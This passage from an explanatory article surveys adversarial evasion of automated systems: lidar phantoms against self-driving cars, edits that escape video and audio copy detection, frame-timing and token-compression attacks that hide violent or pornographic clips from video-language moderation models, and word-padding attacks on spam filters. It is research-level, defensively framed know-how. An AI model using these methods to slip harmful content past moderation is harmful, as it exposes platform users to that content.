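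Their example is an attack that fires laser pulses at a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light, to create a vehicle that isn't there. The direct route is to place this phantom just ahead of the car so that the planner brakes hard, but modern lidars and detectors make it difficult to fake an object within five metres. The indirect route is to create a moving phantom farther away and sustain it over many frames. The later steps make this distant error more dangerous, because the tracker accepts the phantom as a real vehicle, the prediction software extends its path into the car's lane, and the planner brakes for a collision it expects soon.

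The same steps can also remove errors. Trackers tolerate occasional missed detections, so an attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian or vehicle must keep it hidden over consecutive frames, much as with a remembered sign. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that made a vision model miss objects more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on a complete driving system. It also cites a counterexample in which patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver would have had time to react.

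Timing matters for false signs too. Ma and colleagues ran DiffSign and three older attacks in a driving simulator with a complete set of research driving software. The car stopped for DiffSign's false stop sign in all ten runs and never stopped for the others. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to detection range. In a separate outdoor test, a research detector recognised DiffSign's poster from up to 30 metres away, but SIB's only from about 15. One detection may be enough to put a false sign into the software's memory, but the planner still needs enough time to act on it.

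Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that sign attacks generally cause a planning error only if the car has no map data to contradict the camera. Yuan and colleagues propose detailed maps as a defence, since most signs stay in one place. However, a car that always trusted its map over its camera would ignore not only false signs but also any genuine temporary sign, such as one at roadworks, that was missing from the map.

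### When does a second sensor help?

Self-driving cars often combine data from cameras, lidar and radar, a technique called sensor fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) distinguish two main designs in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, a survey of 48 studies. Early fusion combines low-level data before the software looks for objects, for example by projecting lidar points onto the camera image. Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor, then matches detections whose outlines overlap by more than a set amount.

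A second sensor can correct an error if the attack doesn't affect it and the fusion software gives it enough weight. For example, if an attacker removes a vehicle from the lidar data, the camera may still detect it. Lidar can also help when a camera puts a car at the wrong distance, but it is much less useful for reading the number on a speed limit sign.

The benefit also depends on how the software settles disagreements between sensors. If a late-fusion system accepts an object only when the camera and the lidar both report it, an attacker has to fool both sensors to create a phantom, but can hide a real vehicle by fooling either one. If the system accepts anything that either sensor reports, the attacker has to fool both to hide a vehicle, but only one to create a phantom. Real systems can also weigh confidence, distance and past frames, which reduces this trade-off but may not remove it.

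Both surveys describe attacks that use solid objects whose shape or material hides them from both the camera and the lidar, and Khan and colleagues cite one attack that also interferes with radar. A frustum attack interferes only with the lidar. It adds false lidar points along the line of sight to a real object. Because a camera measures direction better than distance, the two sensors agree on the object's direction, and the fused result can take on the false distance.

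Few researchers have measured how often fusion stops an attack. Zhang, Luo and colleagues examined 59 attacks on object detection or localisation and found that only four had been tested against systems that use fusion. Khan and colleagues found that papers on single-sensor attacks often recommend fusion as a defence without testing it. Their own attack combines an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false lidar signals. It produced phantom objects that the fusion software accepted with high confidence, but only in a digital simulation.

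## How does altered video escape copy detection?

Video sites use copy detection to find uploads that reuse a known film, song or banned recording. They compute a fingerprint of each upload, a compact set of features, and compare it with a library of fingerprints from known works. Unlike someone attacking a car's camera from the roadside, an uploader controls every pixel of every frame. To escape detection, the uploader has to alter the video until the fingerprints no longer match, under the content-preserving constraint that it stays worth watching.

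### From upload to match

Shinde and Chiddarwar (2016), in *Recent Advances in Content Based Video Copy Detection*, divide the work into two stages. Offline, the system fingerprints the originals and stores the results in an index. Online, it checks each upload against the index, usually in five steps:

1. Choose a few frames, often one per second, because comparing all of them would take too long. For sound, cut the recording into short segments.
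2. Turn each frame or segment into features, a list of numbers or bits that should change little when someone edits the video.
3. Search the library for the most similar features.
4. Check whether the matches line up in time.
5. Report a copy if the similarity is above a threshold.

The features a detector compares determine which edits can interfere with matching. An early method, the ordinal measure, divides a frame into blocks and ranks them by average brightness. If four blocks in a two-by-two grid, read from top left to bottom right, have brightness values of 40, 90, 120 and 200, their ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4. Brightening the whole frame by 30 leaves the ranks unchanged, but mirroring it left to right changes them to 2, 1, 4, 3.

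Newer systems often use neural networks. One such network, SSCD, learned to give an image and its edited copies similar descriptors, each a list of 512 numbers. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) compared SSCD with PDQ by searching a library of about 99,000 product photographs. PDQ is an older fingerprint from Meta that reduces an image's coarse pattern of light and dark to 256 bits. Both methods handled compression, resizing and colour changes almost perfectly. But when images were cropped to the middle 70% of their width and height, PDQ never ranked the right original first, while SSCD did 98% of the time.

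Aligning the matches in time removes many accidental ones. Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models*, fit a straight line to the matches between an upload and one original:

time in original ≈ a × time in upload + b.

Suppose an upload at 10, 20 and 30 seconds matches the original at 312, 324 and 336 seconds. The line has a = 1.2 and b = 300, so the copied part starts five minutes into the original and plays 20% too fast. A stray match between second 40 of the upload and second 75 of the original lies far from this line, so the system can ignore it. Alignment can therefore handle a change of speed if the individual frames or sounds still match.

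### Most uploads match nothing

A phone app that names songs can return a match on weak evidence, since its users are presumably playing a known song and a wrong answer does little harm. Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* that a website that checks uploads can't do this. Nearly all uploads contain no protected work, and a false match may stop people from posting their own material.

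The risk of false matches grows with the size of the library. If an innocent upload has probability p of accidentally matching any one item, and the library holds N items, the expected number of false matches per innocent upload is N × p. With p at one in ten million and 100,000 items, this is 0.01, or one false match per hundred innocent uploads. With ten million items, it rises to one false match per upload. To get back to 0.01, the operator has to make p a hundred times smaller by raising the match threshold, and some altered copies that used to match will no longer do so.

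Kazempourradi and colleagues measured part of this drop in detection on altered photographs. When they reduced p from one in ten million to one in a hundred million, SSCD's detection rate fell from 71.2% to 69.7%, and that of DINOv2-S, a general-purpose image network, fell from 61.2% to 57.1%.

Lookalikes in the library reduce detection far more. Shops reuse the same artwork on many products, and the researchers had removed most of these near-copies before testing. When they left them in, they had to raise the threshold enough to tell one phone case from another, and SSCD's detection rate fell from 72.5% to 23.6% at the same target rate of false matches. Film clips cause a similar problem because scenes from one film resemble each other. With its descriptors averaged over each clip, SSCD ranked the right original first for 95.8% of altered videos, but only 54.3% of the videos also cleared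 the threshold. The video figures are rough because the researchers set that threshold using just 20 unrelated clips.

Commercial services do not publish how cautious they are about declaring a match. Lifehacker reports that Content ID, YouTube's copy detection system, leans towards false matches, and that YouTube once took down computer-generated static because it sounded like an existing video of static.

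### What viewers put up with

Viewers of a pirated film, like those of the pirated boxing match, tolerate visible changes, so the uploader can alter the video as much as they will accept. According to Lifehacker, unofficial uploads of television episodes may run slightly fast, have lowered voices, be mirrored or have digital snow falling over the picture.

Quartz's *Smart pirates are fooling YouTube's copyright bots by hiding movies* describes a 2016 case in which an uploader put the whole of the 1995 comedy *Clueless* inside a 360-degree video, a format in which viewers can turn to look in any direction. Viewers at first saw the film, slightly sped up. If they turned, they saw that it was playing in what looked like a dance studio, with three women facing away from it. YouTube later removed the video.

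The trick resembles picture-in-picture, an edit in which the copied video fills only part of the frame. A fingerprint of the whole frame then depends mostly on the surroundings. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested eight open video fingerprinting methods on clips shrunk to half size and placed over another clip. The best method ranked the right original first 20% of the time, and four did so less than 1% of the time or never.

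The founder of Adalytics, a firm that analyses advertising campaigns, collected 9,000 examples of possible copyright violations on YouTube, according to a 2025 New York Times article that also appeared in the Oman Observer as *YouTube pirates cashing in on Hollywood's Blockbusters*. The videos had more than 250 million views in total and included films still in cinemas and live college football. Some uploaders had cropped or mirrored the picture, and others had added footage of ordinary people to the end of a film. AdExchanger's *Why Advertisers Can't Figure Out If They're Monetizing Illicit Content On YouTube* (2025) describes football streams that zoomed awkwardly, blurred or changed colour every five minutes or so.

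### Are the edits superstition?

Uploaders edit films to try to evade Content ID, but a film can stay online for other reasons. The cultural critic Mike Rugnetta told Lifehacker that people who think they have beaten the system often "just uploaded content that Content ID wasn't looking for". The owner may never have registered the work, or may have registered it and chosen to leave the copy online for a share of the advertising revenue.

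YouTube said that Content ID flagged 2.2 billion videos in 2024 and that rights holders let about 90% of them stay up. A spokesman objected to calling the videos in the Adalytics research illicit without knowing what each owner had decided. YouTube reviewed 200 of those videos, most of them full-length films, but would not say how many the owners had permitted.

Two small tests support the sceptics. Rugnetta made a playlist of eight anime uploads with distorted pictures, and within two weeks YouTube had blocked five of them. An advertising buyer who contributed to the Adalytics research told AdExchanger that they had downloaded a pirated video that had stayed online for days and uploaded it from another account, and that Content ID flagged it immediately. Both uploads were the same file, so edits to the video don't explain why the first copy survived. The buyer speculated that the rules might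 be stricter in some countries than in others. The owner might also have registered the work between the two uploads.

Acting quickly may matter more than disguising the video. Many of the accounts deleted their videos within a day or two, or replaced them with something innocuous, such as a recording of a video game. If YouTube takes two weeks to block an upload, most of its viewers may already have watched it.

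This evidence doesn't rule out that editing sometimes works. It lacks a comparison between edited and unedited copies of the same registered work, uploaded at the same time from similar accounts. A case where the owner's wishes were clear comes closer to that comparison.

### Copies of the Christchurch video

In March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. Facebook removed the recording and stored its fingerprint so that its systems could block similar videos automatically. It banned every copy, including extracts in news reports. Some copies still got through, but not because Facebook lacked the original's fingerprint or because an owner had allowed them.

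Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reported that the company removed about 1.5 million videos of the attack in the first 24 hours, more than 1.2 million of them at upload. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) put the number removed after posting at about 300,000. So about one in five of the copies Facebook found had appeared on the site before Facebook removed them. If Facebook missed some copies, the share that escaped the upload check was higher.

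Rosen attributed these escapes to the number of different versions in circulation. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. One group kept uploading versions edited to defeat detection. Many other people unintentionally made matching harder by filming a television with a phone, recording their computer screen or re-cutting the footage for a website. Some copies still showed a browser's bookmarks toolbar from an earlier screen recording.

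Facebook's figures don't separate deliberate edits from accidental ones, or show how many copies people posted before the fingerprint was in place. They are still better evidence that visible changes can defeat matching than the YouTube cases are. They also show that an uploader doesn't need to understand the system to evade it, since filming a screen with a phone changes the picture's angle, colours, sharpness and borders at once.

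Facebook responded by using experimental technology to match the soundtracks of videos whose pictures had changed too much. It also shared the 800 versions with other companies through a common database. Adding a new version to the library helps catch further copies of it, but somebody has to find the first one. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* notes that Facebook's count of removed content related to the attack later reached 4.5 million pieces.

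### Moving the peaks of a song

Saadatpanah and colleagues ran a more controlled test on music. They took two songs that commercial systems recognised, used gradients to alter them, and checked whether the systems still recognised them.

The researchers started from the published method behind Shazam, an app that identifies songs. The method computes a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment, and keeps only the peaks, the points stronger than everything around them. The positions of the peaks form the fingerprint. Moderate background noise leaves many peaks in place, and a short excerpt contains enough of them to identify a song.

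The researchers rebuilt this method as a small neural network so they could compute gradients. One layer smooths the sound and the next computes the spectrogram. The network then finds the peaks by comparing each value with the strongest one nearby. The smoothing removes abrupt changes that might fool only this network.

The obvious loss counts the peaks that the altered song shares with the original. Lowering it worked very well on the researchers' own network, where changes that people could not notice removed almost the whole fingerprint. But the attack could succeed by moving each peak a single step on the chart, and a different system would probably still match peaks so close together. The researchers therefore used a loss that pushes the peaks farther away. For each peak i in the original song, it adds a penalty of

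max(0, c − (Wᵢ − Nᵢ)).

Wᵢ is the strongest value in the altered song's spectrogram within a wide window around the old peak, Nᵢ is the strongest value within a narrow window, and c is a chosen margin. Suppose c is 1 and the strongest point in the wide window is still next to the old position. Wᵢ and Nᵢ might then both be 5, and the penalty is 1. If the attack weakens the sound there until Nᵢ is 3.5, while a point farther out still has strength 5, the peak has moved out of the narrow window. The difference is now 1.5, so the penalty is zero.

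The attack uses projected gradient descent to minimise the sum of these penalties, with an l_infinity limit on the change to the sound wave. The attack is therefore norm-bounded, although a music pirate would not need to keep to such a limit. A second version also creates peaks that match those of another song, so that the changes sound more like a remix than noise.

Against the commercial systems, the researchers relied on transfer. They used 30-second extracts from "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" by Stevie Wonder and "Tik Tok" by Kesha. On a scale from 0 to 1, these were the sizes of change that escaped recognition:

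| System | Either version of the attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| AudioTag, a free music recognition service | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Content ID | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The changes that fooled AudioTag were hard to hear. Fooling Content ID required a limit on the changes about three times as large, which made them quite noticeable, though listeners could still recognise the songs immediately. Random noise had to be about three times larger still before Content ID missed the songs.

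This result answers the strongest version of the superstition claim, at least for 2019, because Content ID identified the original songs but not the altered ones. The researchers tried only two songs and reported no success rate, so the result doesn't show how often the attack works. Random noise is also a weak comparison, because a pirate would be more likely to change the pitch or speed, which may disturb a fingerprint more while sounding better.

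Tests on openly available software suggest that a small pitch shift can defeat some audio matching programs. *Applicability and Generalization of Audio Fingerprinting Methods to Speech* (2026) reports that a shift of half a semitone, the smallest tested, cut the retrieval rate to less than 0.1% for audfprint, a program that uses spectrogram peaks. The neural system GraFPrint still found 97% to 98% of recordings after shifts of up to a full semitone.

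Singh and colleagues got a different result with Dejavu, another peak-based program. Dejavu identified 91% of music clips when they changed only the pitch, 25% when they changed only the tempo, and 12% when they changed both. Neither paper explains why the pitch results differ, but the cause may be differences between the programs or the tests. Singh and colleagues also trained a fingerprinting network on pitch and tempo changes, starting from MuQ, a model already trained on large amounts of music. This network identified 87% of clips with both changes.

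Learned fingerprints can miss a copy that looks identical to the original. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran projected gradient descent against image networks whose parameters they had. By changing each pixel by at most two brightness steps out of 255, they pushed every registered image below the matching threshold for both SSCD and DINOv2-S. SSCD missed these images even though it can recognise a picture after half its area has been cropped away. Against a commercial service, an attacker would probably have to compute the changes on a different network and rely on them to transfer.

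### A contest with mostly innocent videos

*The 2023 Video Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Pizzi, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of Meta's Video Similarity Challenge, a larger test of copy detection. Teams had to compare 8,015 test videos with about 40,000 originals. Of the test videos, 6,175 contained nothing from the originals, to imitate the conditions on a real website. The organisers inserted pieces of the originals into the other 1,840 and applied several edits to each, such as crops, overlaid text, changes of speed and simulated screenshots.

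The score, micro-average precision, penalises confident false matches. The organisers put all of a team's reported matches for all videos into one list, with the most confident first. At each correct match, they calculate precision, the share of the list so far that is correct. They add up these values and divide the sum by the total number of true copies. If there are two true copies and the matches are correct, false and correct, in that order, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 2 ≈ 0.83. If the false match comes first, the score falls to (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 ≈ 0.58, even though the system has found the same two copies.

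The winning team, from WeChat, scored 87.2%, compared with 60.5% for the organisers' SSCD baseline. The hardest edits to detect mixed frames from several videos or changed how much of the picture was visible, as cropping and screenshots do. Speed changes were among the easiest, because all the teams compared individual frames.

Part of the improvement came from a shortcut. Every copied segment in the dataset had been edited, so the first- and third-placed teams trained a classifier to recognise edited videos and ignored the rest. Pizzi and colleagues warn that this would not be realistic outside the contest. Fojcik and Syga (2025), in *Counteracting temporal attacks in Video Copy Detection*, gave the winning system 100 unedited copies of videos in its library, and it detected none of them.

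### Attacks on the choice of frames

The contest's winning system sampled one frame from every second of video. Fojcik and Syga tested what happens when an uploader changes a video's timing so that the system samples different frames. They used 1,681 videos from the contest's training data, on which the system scored 0.934 before any new attack.

Suppose a video has 25 frames per second and the system picks frames 0, 25 and 50. At 1.5 times the speed, the video shows 37.5 frames per second, so the system picks frames 0, 37 and 75. Because scenes often change slowly, many of these will resemble frames in the library, but some will not. At this speed, the system's score fell to 0.871, a loss of almost 7%. Playing the videos at half speed, which gives the system more frames to compare, reduced the score by less than 1%. These losses are consistent with the contest's finding that speed changes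 are relatively easy to handle.

Fojcik and Syga proposed choosing frames by their content instead of at fixed time intervals. Their method measures how much each frame differs from the one before, smooths the resulting curve and finds its peaks, which mostly mark changes of scene. It then takes the frame midway between each pair of neighbouring peaks. The test sped up videos without dropping any frames, so the method chose the same frames and scored 0.930 at every speed. Editing software that speeds up a video by dropping frames would alter the curve, and the method might then perform less well.

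A version with heavier smoothing scored 0.926 while processing videos twice as fast as the winning system and storing 56% less data. Speed and storage matter to a website that has to check every upload.

The researchers also blacked out the middle frame of every second. The winning system's score fell to 0.371, while the new method with lighter smoothing scored 0.884. The 0.371 figure is uncertain because the paper reports the same score, to four decimal places, for a variant of its own method under the same attack, and one of the two may be a copying error. Fojcik and Syga call the missing frames imperceptible but report no test with viewers. A black frame every second might well show as a flicker, though people watching a pirated film might tolerate that too.

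The blackout attack also targets systems that sample frames at fixed times. An uploader who knew a system chose frames by scene changes could try to alter the difference curve instead, for example by adding sudden flashes or smoothing over real cuts. Fojcik and Syga did not test an attack designed against their own method.

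## How can changes over time mislead a model that interprets video?

Copy detection compares an upload with known recordings. Other systems interpret what a video shows, for example to find violence on a video site or to describe security footage. They tend to process only some of the frames, and the right answer may depend on how the frames relate to one another. An attacker can therefore choose when to alter a video as well as where.

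### How a model reads a clip

An action-recognition network takes a short sequence of frames and returns one label, such as "ironing". Many of these networks use three-dimensional convolutions, small filters that slide across the picture and along the sequence, so they can respond to movement as well as shape.

A video-language model answers questions about a video. According to *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026), it typically has three parts. A vision encoder turns the frames into features, and a projector compresses these into visual tokens, the units a language model takes as input. The language model then writes an answer based on the tokens and the user's question.

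The language model can take only so many tokens. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, write this limit as

N × P + L ≤ B,

where N is the number of frames, P the number of tokens per frame, L the length of the question and B the limit. If a frame starts as a 14-by-14 grid, it needs 196 tokens. Merging each block of four leaves 49. With room for 8,000 visual tokens, the model could take 40 frames at full detail or 163 compressed ones. Compression has a cost, though. A small picture covering 4% of the frame occupies about eight tokens before merging and only two afterwards.

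### A few frames, or the same frames in another order

In 2017, Google offered a service that labelled videos automatically. *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos* (2017) reports that inserting an unrelated image once every two seconds, or in one frame out of 50, was enough to replace the labels of three sample videos. A follow-up, *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms* (2017), put the image in the first frame of every second and got the same result. This suggests that the service relied on a few frames at predictable times. With white-box access, an attacker may need to change even fewer frames. In *Just One Moment* (2020), perturbing a single frame fooled action-recognition networks almost 100% of the time.

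Reordering a video's frames can change its meaning without altering any single frame. A clip of someone opening a door shows the door closing when the clip is played backwards. Yet *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that a strong model could answer many standard test questions even when the frames were shuffled or reversed.

Newer models use frame order when the question requires it. In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about brief events and tested three models on shuffled frames. Shuffling lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points. On counting questions, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell from 21.4% to 11.0%.

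*Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) tested the extreme case with videos in which every frame looks like noise and a word or shape is visible only through change over time. People recognised more than 98% of them, while the models available in May 2025 recognised none.

### Flickering lights

An attacker can also spread a change over every frame. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) shifted the colour of every pixel in a frame by the same amount, then used a different shift for the next frame. Unlike the rolling-shutter attack, which puts stripes within one image, this flicker leaves no pattern in any single frame. The attacker chooses only three numbers per frame, for red, green and blue. I3D, a widely used network, took 90 frames in these tests, so the attacker chose 270 numbers for a clip with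 about 13.5 million pixel values.

To make the flicker harder to notice, the attack minimises

classification loss + λ(β₁D₁ + β₂D₂).

The first term falls as the network moves towards a wrong answer. D₁ grows with the size of the colour shifts, and D₂ with how abruptly they change. The weights λ, β₁ and β₂ set the balance between the terms. Pony and colleagues reported visibility with two measures, both percentages of the full brightness range. Thickness is the average size of the shift, and roughness is the average change from one frame to the next. The repeating sequences +2, −2, +2, −2 and +2, +2, −2, −2 both have a thickness of 2, but the first has a roughness of 4 and the second only 2.

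On one difficult juggling video, minimising thickness alone gave a thickness of 3.0% and a roughness of 4.8%. Minimising roughness alone gave a thickness of 7.5% and a roughness of 2.2%. The researchers judged the second version less noticeable, although its shifts were more than twice as large.

| Attack on I3D | Videos misclassified | Thickness |
|---|---|---|
| A separate pattern for each video | 100% | 1.0% |
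| One pattern for all videos | 93% | 15.5% |
| One pattern that can start at any frame | 83% | 18.0% |

The pattern used for all videos could shift a value by up to 20% of the brightness range. Random flicker within the same limits fooled I3D as much as 48% of the time, so about half of the attack's success required no knowledge of the network.

For the physical test, Pony and colleagues lit a room with a colour-changing bulb controlled over Wi-Fi. In one example, a person was ironing, and the network's classification changed to "drawing" after the flicker began. The change took a few seconds because the network's 90-frame window first had to fill with altered frames. The researchers showed examples on video but gave no success rate for the physical test. They acknowledged that people could see the general-purpose pattern flicker, so it would suit places where nobody is watching or where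 a flickering bulb would not arouse suspicion.

### The gaps between sampled frames

Video-language models often take a fixed number of evenly spaced frames, whatever the length of the video. If a model takes 16 frames from a three-minute video, the gap between them is 180 / 16 = 11.25 seconds. Ignoring small effects at the ends of the video, a passage of d seconds placed at random has a chance of

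1 − d / gap

of containing no sampled frame, or zero if d is at least as long as the gap. For an eight-second passage, this is 1 − 8 / 11.25, or 29%. Some models always include the first and last frames, which leaves 15 gaps of 12 seconds and raises the chance to 33%.

| Video length | Chance of missing 8 seconds, 16 frames | Chance with 32 frames | Frames needed never to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
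| 1 minute | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| 3 minutes | 29% | 0% | 23 |
| 10 minutes | 79% | 57% | 75 |
| 1 hour | 96% | 93% | 450 |

These chances apply to an attacker who doesn't know which frames the model will sample. An attacker who does know can insert any passage that fits between two sampled frames, and the model will never receive it.

### Content that the model receives but doesn't report

Cao and colleagues inserted violent, criminal or pornographic clips into 200 ordinary videos and asked five open models from 2024 whether the videos contained such material. They used three kinds of alteration, all easy for a person to see. The table shows how often the models answered no.

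| Alteration | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four seconds of the video replaced | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Small picture in the corner of every frame | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| Half-transparent overlay on every frame | 93% | 82% | 93% |

Gaps between frames can't explain the results in the last two rows, because every sampled frame contained the material. They probably don't fully explain the first row either, because 16 frames sampled from a one-minute video are close enough together that a four-second clip will nearly always include one. But the model may give that frame little weight because the other 15 are ordinary.

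Cao and colleagues blame two other weaknesses. The first is token compression, which blurs small details. When they enlarged the corner picture to half the frame's height and width, one model missed it less than 20% of the time, so this model could recognise the material when it was large enough. The second is that the language model makes too little use of the visual tokens. In a separate test, the vision encoder alone identified harmful videos more accurately than the full model. This comparison may exaggerate the loss, since researchers usually test an encoder by training a small classifier for the exact task, while the full model has to answer a general question.

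Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, tested the effect of compression more directly. They collected altered videos that five models had missed and applied eleven defences that clean up the sampled frames. On average, the models then detected only 3.0% of the videos that had harmful content in every frame. Most of these defences remove faint perturbations, which did not cause these failures. When they also switched off or reduced token compression for two of the defences, detection rose from 4.8% to 11.0%. Compression therefore accounts for some of the failures, but the models still missed 89% of the videos. The test used only harmful videos, so it doesn't show whether reducing compression also caused more false alarms.

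More recent models also have trouble with brief events in unaltered videos. The best of the 34 models that Liu and colleagues tested, Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 39.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 84.3% for people on a sample of them. A model got credit for a multiple-choice question only if it chose the right answer under several different orderings of the options. For 300 questions, reviewers checked whether the sampled frames contained enough information to answer. At eight frames per second, the frames nearly always did, but the open models tested were right on only 21% to 32% of those questions.

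### Taking more frames

Sampling more frames per second shortens the gaps between them, but it helps some models much more than others. In tests by Liu and colleagues, going from one frame per second to five raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 26.9% to 38.3%, but 16 frames per second gave only 36.6%. Qwen3.5-27B gained less than two percentage points over the whole range.

Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Frequency Trap*, found a similar limit with simple animations. They asked Gemini 3.6 Flash to count how many times a ball hit a wall. It was right 19.6% of the time at about one frame per second and 29.3% at four. When the researchers supplied frames from just before, during and after every hit, accuracy rose to 68.6%, but the model was still almost always wrong when there were ten or more hits. Missing the right moments therefore explained much of the error, but the model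 also had trouble keeping track of the hits.

The amount of computation grows with the number of frames. According to *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026), Qwen3-VL turns each pair of frames into 448 tokens at a resolution of 896 by 512. To sample at least one frame from any eight-second passage in an hour of video, a defender would need 450 frames, or about 100,000 tokens. An attacker could shorten the passage to two seconds, and the defender would need four times as many frames and tokens.

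Denser sampling also does little against a change that is present in every frame. The same paper reports a faint perturbation, of at most two brightness steps out of 255, that makes Qwen3-VL describe a different video. By the paper's strictest measure, the attack succeeded 55% to 63% of the time, with no clear decline as the sampling rate rose from 0.5 to 4 frames per second. The researchers built a new perturbation for each rate, which an attacker could also do if they knew the rate.

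### Taking frames at random

Random sampling prevents an attacker from knowing where the gaps will be, but some ways of randomising miss more than others. If a model picks 16 moments independently from a three-minute video, the chance that all of them miss an eight-second passage is (1 − 8/180)¹⁶, or 48%. This is worse than the 29% for even spacing, because random moments tend to cluster and leave long gaps elsewhere. It is better to keep the even spacing and choose the starting point at random for each upload. The chance of a miss then stays at about 29% wherever the attacker puts the passage, and the model needs no extra samples.

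An uploader who can try again would still need only three or four attempts on average. Random sampling therefore works best if the site also limits repeat uploads or samples more frames.

### Choosing frames by their content

A model can also score candidate frames for relevance to the user's question and keep only the best ones, which saves tokens in the main model. In *K-frames* (2025), choosing eight frames by content raised InternVL3.5's accuracy at finding a brief detail in a long video from 60.3% to 72.7%, about the same as with 32 evenly spaced frames (72.4%). With 32 chosen frames, accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.9%. But when Liu and colleagues tried two such methods on their questions about brief events, neither consistently beat even spacing. One of them covered 567 of the 609 important events, while even spacing covered 582.

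Choosing frames by relevance could help content moderation, because a question about violence should lead the system to violent frames. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the team behind the 2025 tests of harmful clips, examines this approach. Against the strongest of three selection methods, inserting a four-second clip without further changes succeeded only 16.7% of the time on average. The team then added a perturbation that lowered the clip's relevance scores, so the system discarded most of the clip's frames before the main model received them. This attack required no access to the target system and raised average success to between 84% and 97% across the three selection methods and six models.

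The perturbation stayed within the usual limit of 8/255, but the attacker did not need to hide it from viewers, who only had to recognise the clip. Even under this attack, the selection methods did slightly better than evenly spaced frames, which let the clip through about 96% of the time. But they need more computation, because the system has to score every candidate. One of the three methods runs a full video-language model on 256 frames to choose 32.

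Two simple measures weakened the attack. In one set-up, combining scores from several models reduced its success rate from 93% to about 78%. In another, re-encoding the video at a lower resolution, as many sites already do, reduced it from 94% to 46%, not far above the 21% to 39% that plain insertion achieved against the same selection method. Cao and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about either measure could design the perturbation to account for it.

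They also suggest checking a random sample of the discarded frames, which does not depend on the relevance scores. The protection depends on how many frames the site checks. If four of 100 discarded frames show the harmful clip, checking ten at random has a 35% chance of including at least one. Checking 50 raises this to 94%, but means examining half the frames the site discarded to save computing time.

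## How do spammers get past filters with messages unlike the training data?

A spammer faces only a content constraint, which is that the message must put an advertisement, a link or a request for money in front of a reader. Spammers don't have to start from a particular message, so two messages selling the same product can have no sentences in common. Someone who re-uploads a film or hides a violent clip has less freedom because they have to keep particular footage.

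Spammers who know or guess which features a filter associates with legitimate mail can add enough of them to a message to cross the decision boundary, even if every word in the message appeared thousands of times in the training data. They can also send messages of a kind that was rare in the training data, such as a new type of fraud or a new spelling of a familiar word. The filter then has hardly any evidence, so its classification depends on how it handles unfamiliar input. Many spam messages use both methods.

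### Ten ordinary words against an advertisement

Naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the early 2000s, shows the difference in a few sums. It counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then adds up the evidence:

log-odds of spam = ln [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ ln [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)].

P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent pieces of evidence. A word that is twice as common in legitimate mail as in spam contributes ln(1/2), or about −0.7.

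Suppose that half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero, and that the filter blocks any message with a total above zero. The suspicious words in an advertisement add 6, which means odds of about 400 to 1 that it is spam. The spammer then adds ten common business words, each of which subtracts 0.7:

6 − (10 × 0.7) = −1.

The filter now estimates a 27% probability of spam and delivers the message. The advertisement is intact, and the reader can ignore the extra words.

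If the spammer instead misspelled every suspicious word in a way the filter had never seen, those words would contribute almost nothing, and the total would fall from 6 to about 0. Whether the message got through would then depend on the first term, the filter's starting estimate of how likely a message is to be spam. If 80% of mail is spam, that term is ln 4, or about 1.4, and the filter still blocks the misspelled message. It also blocks the message with ten business words, whose total is now 0.4, but an eleventh word lowers the total to −0.3 and lets the message through.

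### Guessing good words and finding them

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how many added words such an attack needs. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights, but its training adjusts all the weights together to predict the labels. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. The ranges cover four samples of English from which a spammer might draw the words.

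| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The most common words in a sample of English | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 |
| Words much more common in the sample than in spam | 112–257 | 149–735 |
| The first good words found by querying the filter | 59 | 20 |
| The best words found by querying the filter | 29 | 9 |

Adding random dictionary words to spam made filters more likely to catch it. Spammers had already been padding their messages with such words, so the filters had learned to treat them as a sign of spam.

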